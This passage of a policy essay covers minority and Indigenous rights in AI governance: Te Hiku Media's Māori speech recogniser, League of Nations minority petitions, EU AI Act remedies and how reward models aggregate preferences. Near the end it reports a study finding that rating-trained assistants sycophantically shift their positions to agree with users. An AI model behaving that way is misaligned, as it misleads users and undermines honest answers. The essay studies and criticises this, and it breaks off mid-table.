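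- Collective benefit: data systems must let Indigenous peoples gain from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data must show how their work helps Indigenous peoples to govern themselves and to gain as a group.
- Ethics: the rights and welfare of Indigenous peoples should come first throughout the life of the data.

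Of the CARE principles, "authority to control" comes closest to giving a community standing. But no court or regulator enforces the principles, so a community has this authority only where a law, a contract or a willing institution grants it.

Data protection law seldom gives communities control over data, because it mainly gives rights to the individuals whom data identifies. If a woman uploads her family tree to a commercial ancestry website, her consent may satisfy the law, but the tree also describes ancestors she shares with hundreds of relatives whom nobody asked. Māori widely regard genealogy as sacred. Kukutai describes software from a Māori company, Āhau, that keeps genealogical records encrypted on families' own devices and storage, so the company has no copy.

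Data protection law generally stops applying once nobody can identify the individuals in the data, but a model trained on thousands of anonymous recordings can still imitate a community's speech or repeat knowledge that the community restricts to certain people.

New Zealand is a relatively favourable place to claim collective rights. Māori are about 17 per cent of the population, and the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds their authority over their treasures, which many now take to include data. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* goes further, saying the treaty guarantees Māori rights to data about them. Yet Kukutai points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. *Power to the People?* (2022), which discusses Māori data as a case of participatory AI, claims that existing laws often require communities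 to be key decision-makers. That seems too optimistic for New Zealand, where communities have to rely mainly on contracts and on keeping possession of their data.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five tribes. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika), says that elders and other native speakers met in 2013 and passed two resolutions that began its move to digital technology. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of archived audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow. In 2018 it won money from a government fund to teach computers Māori.

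A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku's staff first asked elders to read phrases aloud at the station, but they needed far more speech, so they ran a public campaign with a $5,000 prize for the group that sent in the most. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, published by NVIDIA, which supplies software that Te Hiku uses. One contributor, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases. A blog post, *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), quotes her recalling Te Hiku's promise to be guardian of the recordings while speakers still owned their audio.

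Te Hiku calls its terms the Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku must manage the data according to Māori custom and return any benefit to the source. It doesn't release the data openly, because it thinks most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology and would be colonised again, this time digitally. Outsiders must sign a legally binding agreement before they can use the recogniser through an online interface. Kukutai lists surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data among the forbidden uses.

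The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Over the model's history, the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the team replaced Mozilla's DeepSpeech design with a newer one from NVIDIA, so the figures don't show which change helped more. Leoni and colleagues all work for Te Hiku and used its own test set, so the result is hard to compare with other companies' claims.

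But the people who wrote the test set also knew when not to trust the score. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling doesn't change. Engineers produced a new version that handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate. However, it sometimes turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense, so the language specialists held back the release. They were willing to accept another fault, confusing the tense markers "ko" and "kua", because either word gave a grammatical sentence.

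A speech recognition model's score can improve while the model gets worse at the dialect of the people who own it. Suppose an older model makes 120 errors in 1,000 words. A new one recovers 40 words that the old one lost when speakers changed, but splits ten dialect words in two. Each split counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra word. The total falls to 100, and the error rate drops from 12 to 10 per cent.

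The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the fault. They added about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents, from the project that ran the public campaign, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further.

### What outsiders could still do

The licence binds only those who sign it. A company that never uses Te Hiku's interface can train a Māori model on recordings from elsewhere. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, includes Māori among its dozens of languages, and its release alarmed people who feared losing control of their language data, as Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports. Copyright may protect a recording, but nobody can license a language's grammar and vocabulary. A customer who signs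 could also secretly break the agreement, and Te Hiku would have to discover the breach and then pay for a lawsuit.

Two researchers, Keegan and Eng, built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). This is encouraging for small communities that want their own tools, but it also means that controlling most of the recordings may not stop outsiders from building such tools too.

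### What Indigenous representatives asked for in Geneva

IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that every government had an equal seat at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, and that organisations and individuals made more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Giving governments equal seats does little for a people who disagree with their own government.

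Ibrahim attended the Dialogue and joined discussions on the environment and Indigenous rights. In an interview with Obara (2026) published in August, she asked world leaders to require Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent for any AI system, policy or building project that affects them, their land or their data. She would apply this requirement to activities ranging from mining minerals for hardware to using AI tools in villages. She also wanted companies to let communities challenge or remove harmful representations, and African governments to assess the environmental and social effects of data centres.

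A week after the Dialogue opened, the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held a panel on AI, also in Geneva. Its seven independent experts advise the UN Human Rights Council (CADE, *UN expert mechanism to discuss Indigenous Peoples’ rights in conflict and AI*). Representatives complained in a joint statement there that governments, academics and businesses were turning their languages and knowledge into datasets for AI (Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, *EMRIP19*, 2026). They said that consent "cannot be reduced to simply clicking a box", because the knowledge is collective and communities must decide under their own customary laws. They asked for funding for Indigenous-led digital infrastructure and for technologies that communities control directly, and urged the experts to issue guidance on AI.

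Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku, who delivered the statement, is from the Ryukyu Islands in southern Japan. Japan recognises the Ainu as an Indigenous people but not the Ryukyuans, so they can't count on Japan to represent them as a people at the Dialogue.

These demands go further than a recommendation from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) that UN bodies working on AI ensure the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous peoples. An organiser can include people just by inviting them, but a consent requirement means stopping if they refuse. A strict consent rule would be hard to apply to a general model that affects thousands of communities at once, since a single refusal could stop it for everyone. Letting each community withhold its own data or refuse a data centre on its own land would be easier, but it would give communities less influence over models that others build.

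### Scraped text, borrowed software and rented computers

The caucus says that companies and others are already scraping Indigenous languages, oral histories and faces. A new licence can't undo that. Deleting a recording from a collection doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and a developer may have to retrain the model to be sure of removing it. Ibrahim's proposal to let communities challenge what a model produces is more practical in such cases, though it doesn't remove the data.

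Te Hiku's recogniser also depends on a design from NVIDIA. This dependence matters less if the community has a copy that it can keep running, as it could with Keegan and Eng's synthetic voice, which works offline on a local machine. A community that can use a model only through a company's servers is more vulnerable, because the company can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.

Renting computers on negotiated terms is a compromise. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes an agreement between Microsoft and the office of the Māori trustee to store Māori data locally and govern it under a Māori framework. The office became the anchor tenant of Microsoft's New Zealand data centres, and being such a large customer gave it bargaining power that a community like the Hula speakers could not match. Local storage may also not protect the data from American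 law, since US authorities can in some cases order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

Refusing general models altogether would also have drawbacks. Chagas describes how Cacique Alex, an Indigenous leader in Brazil, used generative AI to understand the legal language of a bill that threatened his community's rights, then checked the answer with someone he trusted before acting.

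### Who speaks for the community

People from across New Zealand gave recordings to the 2018 campaign, but Te Hiku is accountable to five Far North tribes. Contributors from other tribes therefore have to trust its guardianship. Even within the five tribes, 84 per cent of members live outside the region and may find it harder to influence the organisation.

Māori also disagree about which collective the data belongs to. Taiuru, a Māori technology specialist, has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's and questions whether "Māori data" is a suitable term. Some of the labels Kukutai describes state that several communities have rights in the same material. Te Kāhui Raraunga's *Terms of use* for a data platform for tribes require people to apply before they can act as a tribe's information manager. A procedure like this can help establish whom the tribe's leaders have authorised, but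 it can't settle whether members support those leaders.

Members of a community may want to share more data than their leaders allow. Suppose a Māori programmer wants to build a large open collection of recordings so that any phone can understand her language. Te Hiku's agreement forbids her to use its interface for this, just as it forbids a foreign company. She can still recruit and record volunteers herself, but that is much slower. Te Hiku acknowledges in its own history that withholding Indigenous knowledge to protect it can keep it from the community's own people and stop them passing it on.

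Some members may want less sharing than their community's leaders do. If an elder objects to her voice appearing in a tribal model, her best defence against those leaders may be individual privacy rights, even though such rights protect communities poorly. Collective consent should therefore add to individual consent rather than replace it, so that neither a tribal council nor a company can use a member's voice without her permission.

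### Self-rule or a setting

Developers could offer each community a version of a general model that speaks its language and follows its customs. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pluralism that such an offer might include. Outcome pluralism means a system can produce different outputs for different people. Procedural pluralism means the people affected have authority over how the system works, including its categories, tests and later revisions.

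One of Mushkani's examples comes from an earlier project on images of public spaces, which involved 30 community organisations. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then trained an image model on 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, using majority votes. People preferred the new model's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons remained neutral. Mushkani argues that a neutral answer may express a real disagreement or a judgement that depends on context, which a forced choice between two images would hide. Mushkani uses the example to illustrate this problem, not to measure how common it is.

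By this standard, a menu that lets Māori users choose a regional accent is only a setting, since the developer decides which accents appear and can remove them. A community has much more authority over a model it can download, retrain and keep, even if the model inherits assumptions from its original training data. A community with few engineers may reasonably prefer a good setting to a model it can't maintain, but it would still need a contractual right to write the tests, refuse an update and keep the old version running. Without those powers, a community in Te Hiku's position could have noticed that the new version no longer worked for its dialect, but the developer could have released it anyway because the error rate had fallen.

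## Rights, complaints and outside guarantors

A community's contract with a developer gives little protection unless somebody can enforce it, and the same is true of any protection that doesn't depend on votes. Such a protection needs a rule that limits what those in power may do, a person or body entitled to complain when they break it, a decision-maker independent of them, and a remedy, such as compensation or a fresh decision. A group that loses every vote can still win a case, because a judge decides whether the majority broke the rule, regardless of how many people supported what it did.

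### The League of Nations minority treaties

The League of Nations, an organisation of states founded after the First World War, supervised the first large international system of this kind. The peace settlement had created states such as Poland and Czechoslovakia and enlarged others such as Romania, all with large minorities. The victorious powers made these states promise to treat their minorities fairly, and imposed the same terms on defeated states such as Hungary. Albania, the Baltic states and Iraq made similar promises as a condition of joining the League. The system eventually covered 17 states and territories, according to *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947), a memorandum by United Nations staff.

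Poland's treaty served as the model. It guaranteed:

- life, liberty and freedom of religion for everyone in the country;
- equality before the law and equal access to public jobs for all citizens;
- free use of any language in private life, business, religion and the press, and adequate facilities for using it in court;
- the right of minorities to run schools, charities and religious institutions at their own expense;
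- public primary schooling in a minority's language, and a fair share of public money for its institutions, in districts where it was a considerable proportion of the population.

The treaties protected racial, linguistic and religious minorities of any size, but not political minorities or social classes. Unlike the Moravian system, they did not require members to register. In Upper Silesia, a region divided between Germany and Poland, a separate convention barred officials from checking whether someone belonged to a minority. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which heard disputes between states, upheld that ban in 1928. Poland later tried to keep children out of German schools because they had failed a language test, but the Court ruled against this in 1931.

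### How a petition travelled

Only a member of the League's Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, could formally accuse a state of breaking its promises. No member ever began a case unprompted, since this would have meant a public quarrel with another government. In practice every case started with a petition, usually from members of a minority, which went through four stages:

1. The League's secretary-general checked that the petition was not anonymous, used no violent language, did not ask for the minority to break away, and raised new facts that a treaty covered.
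2. The accused government received a copy. It had three weeks to say whether it would reply and two months to send its reply.
3. Three members of the Council, or up to five after 1929, studied the case in private. None could represent the accused state, its neighbours or a country whose majority shared the minority's ethnicity. They never heard the petitioner in person or sent anyone to investigate on the spot. They could drop the case, negotiate quietly with the government or refer the matter to the Council.
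4. The Council debated the case in public. The accused government took a seat and a vote, but the petitioner could not speak. Decisions had to be unanimous, so the government could block any decision against it.

The League therefore had clear rules, but its petitioners had no standing. A petition only gave the Council information, and any remedy required the consent of the state that had done the harm.

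The Permanent Court offered more, because any Council member could sue a state there without its consent and obtain a binding judgment. But only states could appear before the Court, so a minority needed a friendly government on the Council to sue for it. Only Germany ever brought a minority case. It did so three times, always on behalf of Germans in Poland, and withdrew two of the cases before judgment.

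Upper Silesia had a stronger procedure. Members of minorities there could complain to a local office and then to an international commission, or petition the Council directly. Associations, including the regional branch of the Union of Poles in Germany, could also complain (Chałupczak 2012). In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish warehouse worker who had lost his job in the German part of the region, petitioned the Council against the Nazi government's anti-Jewish laws. Germany conceded that the region's convention took precedence over these laws, and largely kept them out of Upper Silesia until the convention expired in 1937. No minority treaty protected Jews elsewhere in Germany.

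### How many petitions succeeded

Between June 1929 and June 1939 the League received 585 petitions and accepted 338 for examination. The number received peaked at 204 in 1930–31 and fell to 4 in 1938–39.

Few petitions reached the Council. The British foreign secretary told MPs that by April 1931 the Council had decided only eight under the ordinary procedure (Hansard, 1931). Another 32 had concerned Upper Silesia, which suggests that a direct right to complain made a difference, although the region was also unusually tense and its minorities were well organised.

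The League of Nations accepted 122 minority petitions in 1932–36, not counting supplementary ones, and put 16 on the Council's agenda, according to British government figures in Hansard (1937). By the time the government gave these figures, the League had decided 105 of the 122. About two-thirds of those ended without proof of a breach, and in the others, roughly 35, the petitioners received "some form of satisfaction". The government did not explain what counted as satisfaction, and as a Council member Britain was reporting on a process it helped to run. Outsiders could not easily check its account because the League ordinarily published only totals. When an MP asked which minorities had sent the petitions accepted in 1930–31, the government could not tell him, according to Hansard (1932).

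Supporters of quiet negotiation thought that public condemnation would embitter governments and feed propaganda by people who wanted to move borders. A low number of Council cases may therefore hide some useful settlements. The United Nations memorandum concludes that minorities' rights were protected on the whole and that no minority suffered a regime of persecution, but it attributes this mostly to political conditions in the 1920s rather than to the procedure. It overstates how well minorities were protected. In 1930, for example, Polish police and soldiers beat Ukrainian villagers and destroyed their property in a campaign of collective punishment.

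### The Greek schools in Albania

In 1933 Albania amended its constitution to close every private school. Its Greek minority lost its Greek-language schools, and the League of Nations received petitions. Albania had promised minorities an "equal right" to maintain schools at their own expense. It replied that it had kept this promise because the ban also applied to the majority, and that letting only the Greeks keep private schools would give them a privilege.

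The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an advisory opinion. *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935) rejects the Albanian argument by distinguishing equality in law from equality in fact. Equality in law rules out discrimination of any kind, whereas equality in fact "may involve the necessity of different treatment". A ban that applied to everyone would give the majority a privilege, because Albanian-speaking children would still find suitable schools in the state system and Greek-speaking children would not. The Court also held that the promised right was a minimum. If Albania gave its majority a wider right, it had to extend that right to minorities, but it could not deny minorities the minimum by denying it to everybody.

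Three of the eleven judges dissented, including the Court's president. Hurst, Rostworowski and Negulesco saw no adequate reason to find that the closures broke Albania's promise. The text gives their reading some support, since "equal right" most naturally means the same right as other people have. The majority answered that on this reading a government could abolish the protection at any time, as long as it did so for everyone.

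An AI company could argue, as Albania did, that it treats everyone equally because the same rule applies to all. It might say this of an appeal form that exists only in English, since every user gets the same form. By the Court's reasoning, users who can't read English would not have an equal right of appeal. The opinion doesn't bind companies, but its distinction between equality in law and equality in fact matters wherever a rule requires equal treatment without saying which kind.

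### Poland's refusal to cooperate

In September 1934 the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that Poland would refuse "all co-operation" with international supervision of its minorities until a uniform system was in force. He added that Polish law would continue to protect those minorities. According to the New Zealand delegation's report to its parliament, the British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied the next day that no country could release itself from such obligations by acting alone.

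Simon was right about the law, but the League could do little. The Council needed Poland's consent to settle a case. A Council member could still have sued Poland in the Court, but only Germany had ever done so, and it had announced its withdrawal from the League in 1933.

Beck's complaint about unequal treatment had some basis. Germany was the only great power with minority obligations, and only for part of Upper Silesia. Italy had none, although it was suppressing German-language schooling in South Tyrol. JTA's *Minor Powers Amaze League by Their Stand* reports that Yugoslavia, speaking also for Czechoslovakia and Romania, supported Poland's proposal for a general system. The Netherlands agreed that such a system should be limited to Europe, but protested sharply against Beck's declaration. Opponents of a general system said that the treaties had addressed special circumstances, and that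 extending them would create an artificial problem in countries that had none. In 1933 Haiti suggested getting round the dispute with a convention protecting everyone's rights, whether or not they belonged to a minority, but the Assembly took no action on it.

Petitions fell from 68 in 1933–34 to 19 in 1935–36. Poland's refusal and the League's wider loss of authority may each have discouraged petitioners. The episode does show that binding only some governments gave them a grievance they could use to justify leaving, and that the guarantor had no effective response when one of them left.

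### A benefit claimant under EU law

Suppose a Roma woman in an EU country applies for housing benefit. The office uses an AI system to estimate the risk of fraud, and the system gives her a high score because she has often changed address. A clerk relies on the score and refuses her claim, although she qualifies.

The EU's AI Act generally classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, which creates extra duties for the developer and the office. Many of those duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table shows what she could use in October 2026.

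| Protection | Does it apply now? | What it offers her |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | No, from December 2027 | A check on the system before the office uses it |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Since August 2026, but its reach is uncertain | An account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Complaint to a regulator (Article 85) | Since August 2026 | A regulator that must take her complaint into account |
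| Data protection law | Yes | Information, a reviewable complaint, compensation |
| Representative action for consumers | Yes, mainly against businesses | An order to stop or to compensate |
| Appeal against the refusal under national law | Yes | The benefit itself |

Article 27 would require the office to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover how and how often the office will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the office will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, but not to an ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI.

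This could help her if the office noticed that Roma families move more often than others. But the office assesses itself. It must notify a regulator of the results but doesn't need approval, and Article 27 doesn't oblige it to consult Roma organisations. Data protection law already requires a similar assessment for many automated decisions. There the office must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which gives it a lot of discretion.

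After the refusal she could ask for an explanation under Article 86, which covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affect a person. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The office could therefore argue that it owes her nothing under this article until December 2027. Even then, the Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

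Her right to complain under Article 85 has a similar gap. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain, even if they weren't harmed, so an association could do it for her. But most of the duties that the office might break don't apply yet. She could complain now about a breach of the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. The regulator must take the complaint into account but does not have to give her a ruling or her benefit. Like a League petition, her complaint gives information to an authority that decides whether to act.

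The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is more useful to her at present. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rule may still cover the refusal even if a clerk signed it. In 2025 the court ruled for an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If a data protection authority ignores a complaint for three months, the complainant can take the authority to court, a power that petitioners to the League did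 not have over the Council.

Under the GDPR, she can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for her, and countries may let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. The AI Act's rules can also be enforced under the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers. That directive covers claims against traders, so it would help against a bank or an insurer but probably not against a benefits office. Equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, are a better prospect. A 2024 directive requires each country to give them a role in court, but lets it choose whether they can bring cases in their own name or only support victims.

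None of these routes replaces an ordinary appeal. A national tribunal can examine her eligibility and order the office to pay without learning how the fraud score worked, though this would correct only her case and the system would stay in use.

### The Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, give affected people enough information to contest decisions, and let them complain to a competent authority. The convention would cover the housing office directly, because it applies to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

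The convention creates no court or complaints body of its own. The states that join review one another's progress in a conference, so a person with a complaint would still depend on the authorities in her own country. If they failed her, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but only after exhausting her options in the national courts.

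American law offers less protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, which left unintended effects to federal agencies. An order by President Trump in April 2025 told agencies to give cases about unintended effects low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on them. A fraud score that penalises frequent movers would be hard to challenge under Title VI, because it could harm Roma without anyone intending it to.

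Job applicants have more legal recourse because federal employment law still lets them sue over practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason. In 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for Derek Mobley to bring a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs without success.

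States have gone in different directions. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans AI intended to discriminate, specifies that unequal effects alone don't prove intent, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. State protections may also be fragile, since another presidential order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

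### Contestability as a complement to participation

All these procedures begin after somebody else has made a decision. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that affected groups also need ways to challenge what AI companies decide in the first place. They use "contestability" to mean that a governance system permits such challenges and responds to them.

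Their argument starts from AI companies' many promises to serve the public interest, a standard that people interpret in conflicting ways. Companies have tried to settle its meaning by polling users or holding deliberative assemblies. A poll identifies the most popular choice, but a majority may not support addressing a threat that only a marginalised group experiences. An assembly may listen better, but the company usually decides who attends, what they discuss and whether to act on their advice. Its participants also may not represent everyone a general-purpose model will affect. Contestability lets the people left out object afterwards, and the prospect of an objection gives the company a reason to consider them beforehand.

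Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions. The first is that people can organise. Most complaint procedures deal with individuals, who often lack the time and money to use them. In class actions, lawyers may need to prove a concrete injury and calculate each person's damages separately, and low damages make the work unattractive. Groups that bring in little revenue have trouble getting a company's attention informally. Cohen and Suzor would therefore give public interest groups a formal role both when companies write rules and when something goes wrong, and would admit them by objective criteria instead of by invitation.

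The second condition is a separation of powers, so that no single person or body makes the rules, applies them and judges complaints. In a company, safety auditors and ethics boards could check executives if the executives could not dismiss or bypass them. Such internal checks have a poor record. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership in 2022, and most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones without consulting the board. Outside bodies can also help, for example when a government customer writes public-interest terms into its contract and enforces them.

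The third condition is access to information that the company doesn't control. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayment from people on benefits, shows how these conditions work together. Direct complaints alone did not end the scheme. Its faults came out through social media campaigns, a whistleblower, journalists, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission.

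More ways to object mean more delay, and well-organised interests can use them better than weak ones. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that a separation of powers acts as a brake, and that marginalised groups already do an unequal share of the campaigning. They also accept that courts need enforceable limits on AI before they can intervene. A persistent minority, such as speakers of a neglected language, may have no such limit to rely on, and a formal place in rule-making lets it propose one without ensuring that it is adopted. Contestability therefore works best after somebody has entrenched a minimum protection that the majority can't easily remove. The Court held that Albania's promise had done this.

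### Harm that no single case reveals

The Roma claimant knows that the office refused her, but not whether it treats Roma worse than other people. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply, 500 of them Roma, and the system wrongly refuses 9 per cent of the Roma and 3 per cent of the others.

| | Eligible applicants | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 500 | 45 | 9% |
| Others | 9,500 | 285 | 3% |

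If one in ten of those refused complains, the office receives four or five complaints from Roma and 28 or 29 from everyone else. Staff who read them one by one might conclude that the system mainly harms the majority. They would have to compare refusal rates to see that a Roma applicant is three times as likely to be refused.

Unequal error rates are harder to prove for very small groups. If only 50 eligible applicants were Roma, a 9 per cent error rate would produce four or five wrong refusals, instead of the one or two expected at 3 per cent. But a system with a 3 per cent error rate for everyone would still produce four or more in a group that size about 6 per cent of the time. The office could plausibly blame chance, and the group might have to wait years for enough cases to prove otherwise.

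EU equality law partly meets the difficulty by shifting the burden of proof. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, which can include statistics, the other side must show that there was none. But she still needs the statistics, and many offices don't record ethnicity, partly to protect minorities from misuse of the data. A regulator or equality body with the power to obtain and compare records would serve her better than another individual right. In the Netherlands, for example, parents claiming childcare benefit couldn't see that the tax authority's risk system used nationality as one factor in choosing which claims to check. The Dutch data protection authority investigated, found the practice discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

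Those parents also illustrate a second problem, that people can't complain about an AI system they don't know exists. The AI Act will require offices to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot doesn't help someone who receives a letter from a clerk. The GDPR entitles that person to ask, but they must first suspect that a system was involved. Offices could, at little cost, name the system and the body that hears complaints in every refusal letter.

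The third problem is that the law may not list her group. EU directives prohibit discrimination in social benefits on grounds of race or ethnic origin, so a Roma claimant can rely on them. A disabled or gay claimant has weaker protection, because the directive that covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work. None of these directives covers language, although the League's treaties protected it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list that includes language and leaves room for other grounds, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law.

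An AI system can also disadvantage people for a shared trait that legislators wouldn't think to list. A benefit fraud score may penalise everyone who has moved house four times in three years, including seasonal workers, students and women who have left violent partners. They don't know one another and have no organisation to complain for them. A rule requiring offices to check the facts of a case before refusing a benefit because of a score would protect all of them without naming any group.

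## How rules for combining preferences treat minorities

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, text or model behaviour. Elections use such rules, and so does chatbot training, because developers have to build one model from the judgements of people who disagree. Aggregation rules settle matters that legal rights leave open, such as how a model answers questions about religion. Some can produce a result that reflects none of a minority's preferences, even if all its members took part on equal terms.

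### From ratings to a reward score

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the chance that a rater prefers X:

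P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer X and ten prefer Y. The formula fits these choices best when X scores 2.2 points higher than Y, which gives a 0.9 chance that a rater prefers X. The scores don't record who the ten were, or whether the same ten people lose on every prompt. The language model then learns to give the higher-scoring answer to everyone, including the ten. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which softens the effect. If the penalty is weak, though, a 90 to 10 split among raters can become nearly 100 to 0 in the model's answers.

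Cleaning the data can make this worse. Bao and colleagues object that alignment datasets leave out examples on which raters disagree, as if disagreement were an error. If a developer keeps only the comparisons on which at least 80 per cent of raters agree, a comparison that splits them 60 to 40 is dropped, while one that splits them 90 to 10 is kept with the majority's choice recorded as the right answer. Only a minority of more than 20 per cent can therefore stop a comparison from shaping the model.

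### Averages and the worst-off group

Now suppose we know how much each answer is worth to the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Worth to each of the 90 | Worth to each of the 10 | Mean | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Z | 9 | 5 | 8.6 | 5 |

If X and Y are the only options, a rule that maximises the mean score picks X, which averages 9.0 to Y's 6.9, although X is worthless to the minority. Maximin, which maximises the score of the worst-off group, picks Y.

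Adding Z doesn't change either choice, but it shows how much the majority can lose under maximin. Moving from Y to Z would take one point from each of the ten and give two points to each of the 90, yet maximin still selects Y. It would even rank an answer worth 6.2 to the majority and 6.1 to the minority above Y, although each of the 90 would lose 0.8 points and each of the ten would gain only 0.1. A compromise is to set a floor and then maximise the mean. If every group must get at least 5, the rule excludes X and selects Z. Bao and colleagues recommend hard limits of this kind for values such as safety, because in a single score a high mark for helpfulness can hide a serious violation of something else. The same reasoning supports a floor for each group, because a high mean can hide a low score for a minority.

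Maximin and the floor both assume that a score of 6 means the same thing to each group, and they give people a reason to exaggerate their losses.

Pairwise ratings protect a minority even less than the mean does, because they record which answer people prefer but not by how much. If Y were worth 100 to each of the ten, its mean would rise to 16.3, higher than X's. But the raters would still choose X by 90 to 10, so the reward model would learn the same scores as before.

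A model could also vary its answers. If it gave X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, its answers would match the population's preferences in proportion, but a member of the minority would still usually get X. On average, the answers would be worth 0.6 to her and 9.7 to a member of the majority. Matching the answer to the user would work better, at least for conversations that affect only that user.

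Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, see a different danger, which is that assistants trained on ratings tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The model seems to respect many views, but each user, in the minority or not, hears only their own repeated back. In a small test of two models on contested questions, both tended to follow the user's opinion, often changing position without a good reason. The researchers acknowledge that the test depends on what they count as a good reason. The larger problem for a persistent minority is that agreeable answers in private don't help it change a policy that applies to everyone.

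### Group-informed consensus

Polis is an online tool for finding points of agreement in large groups. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software sorts people into opinion groups by how they voted, then gives each statement a group-informed consensus score by multiplying one fraction for each group:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

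Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, and they set the estimate at one half for a group that hasn't voted. The table applies the formula to a group of 90 and a group of 10.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
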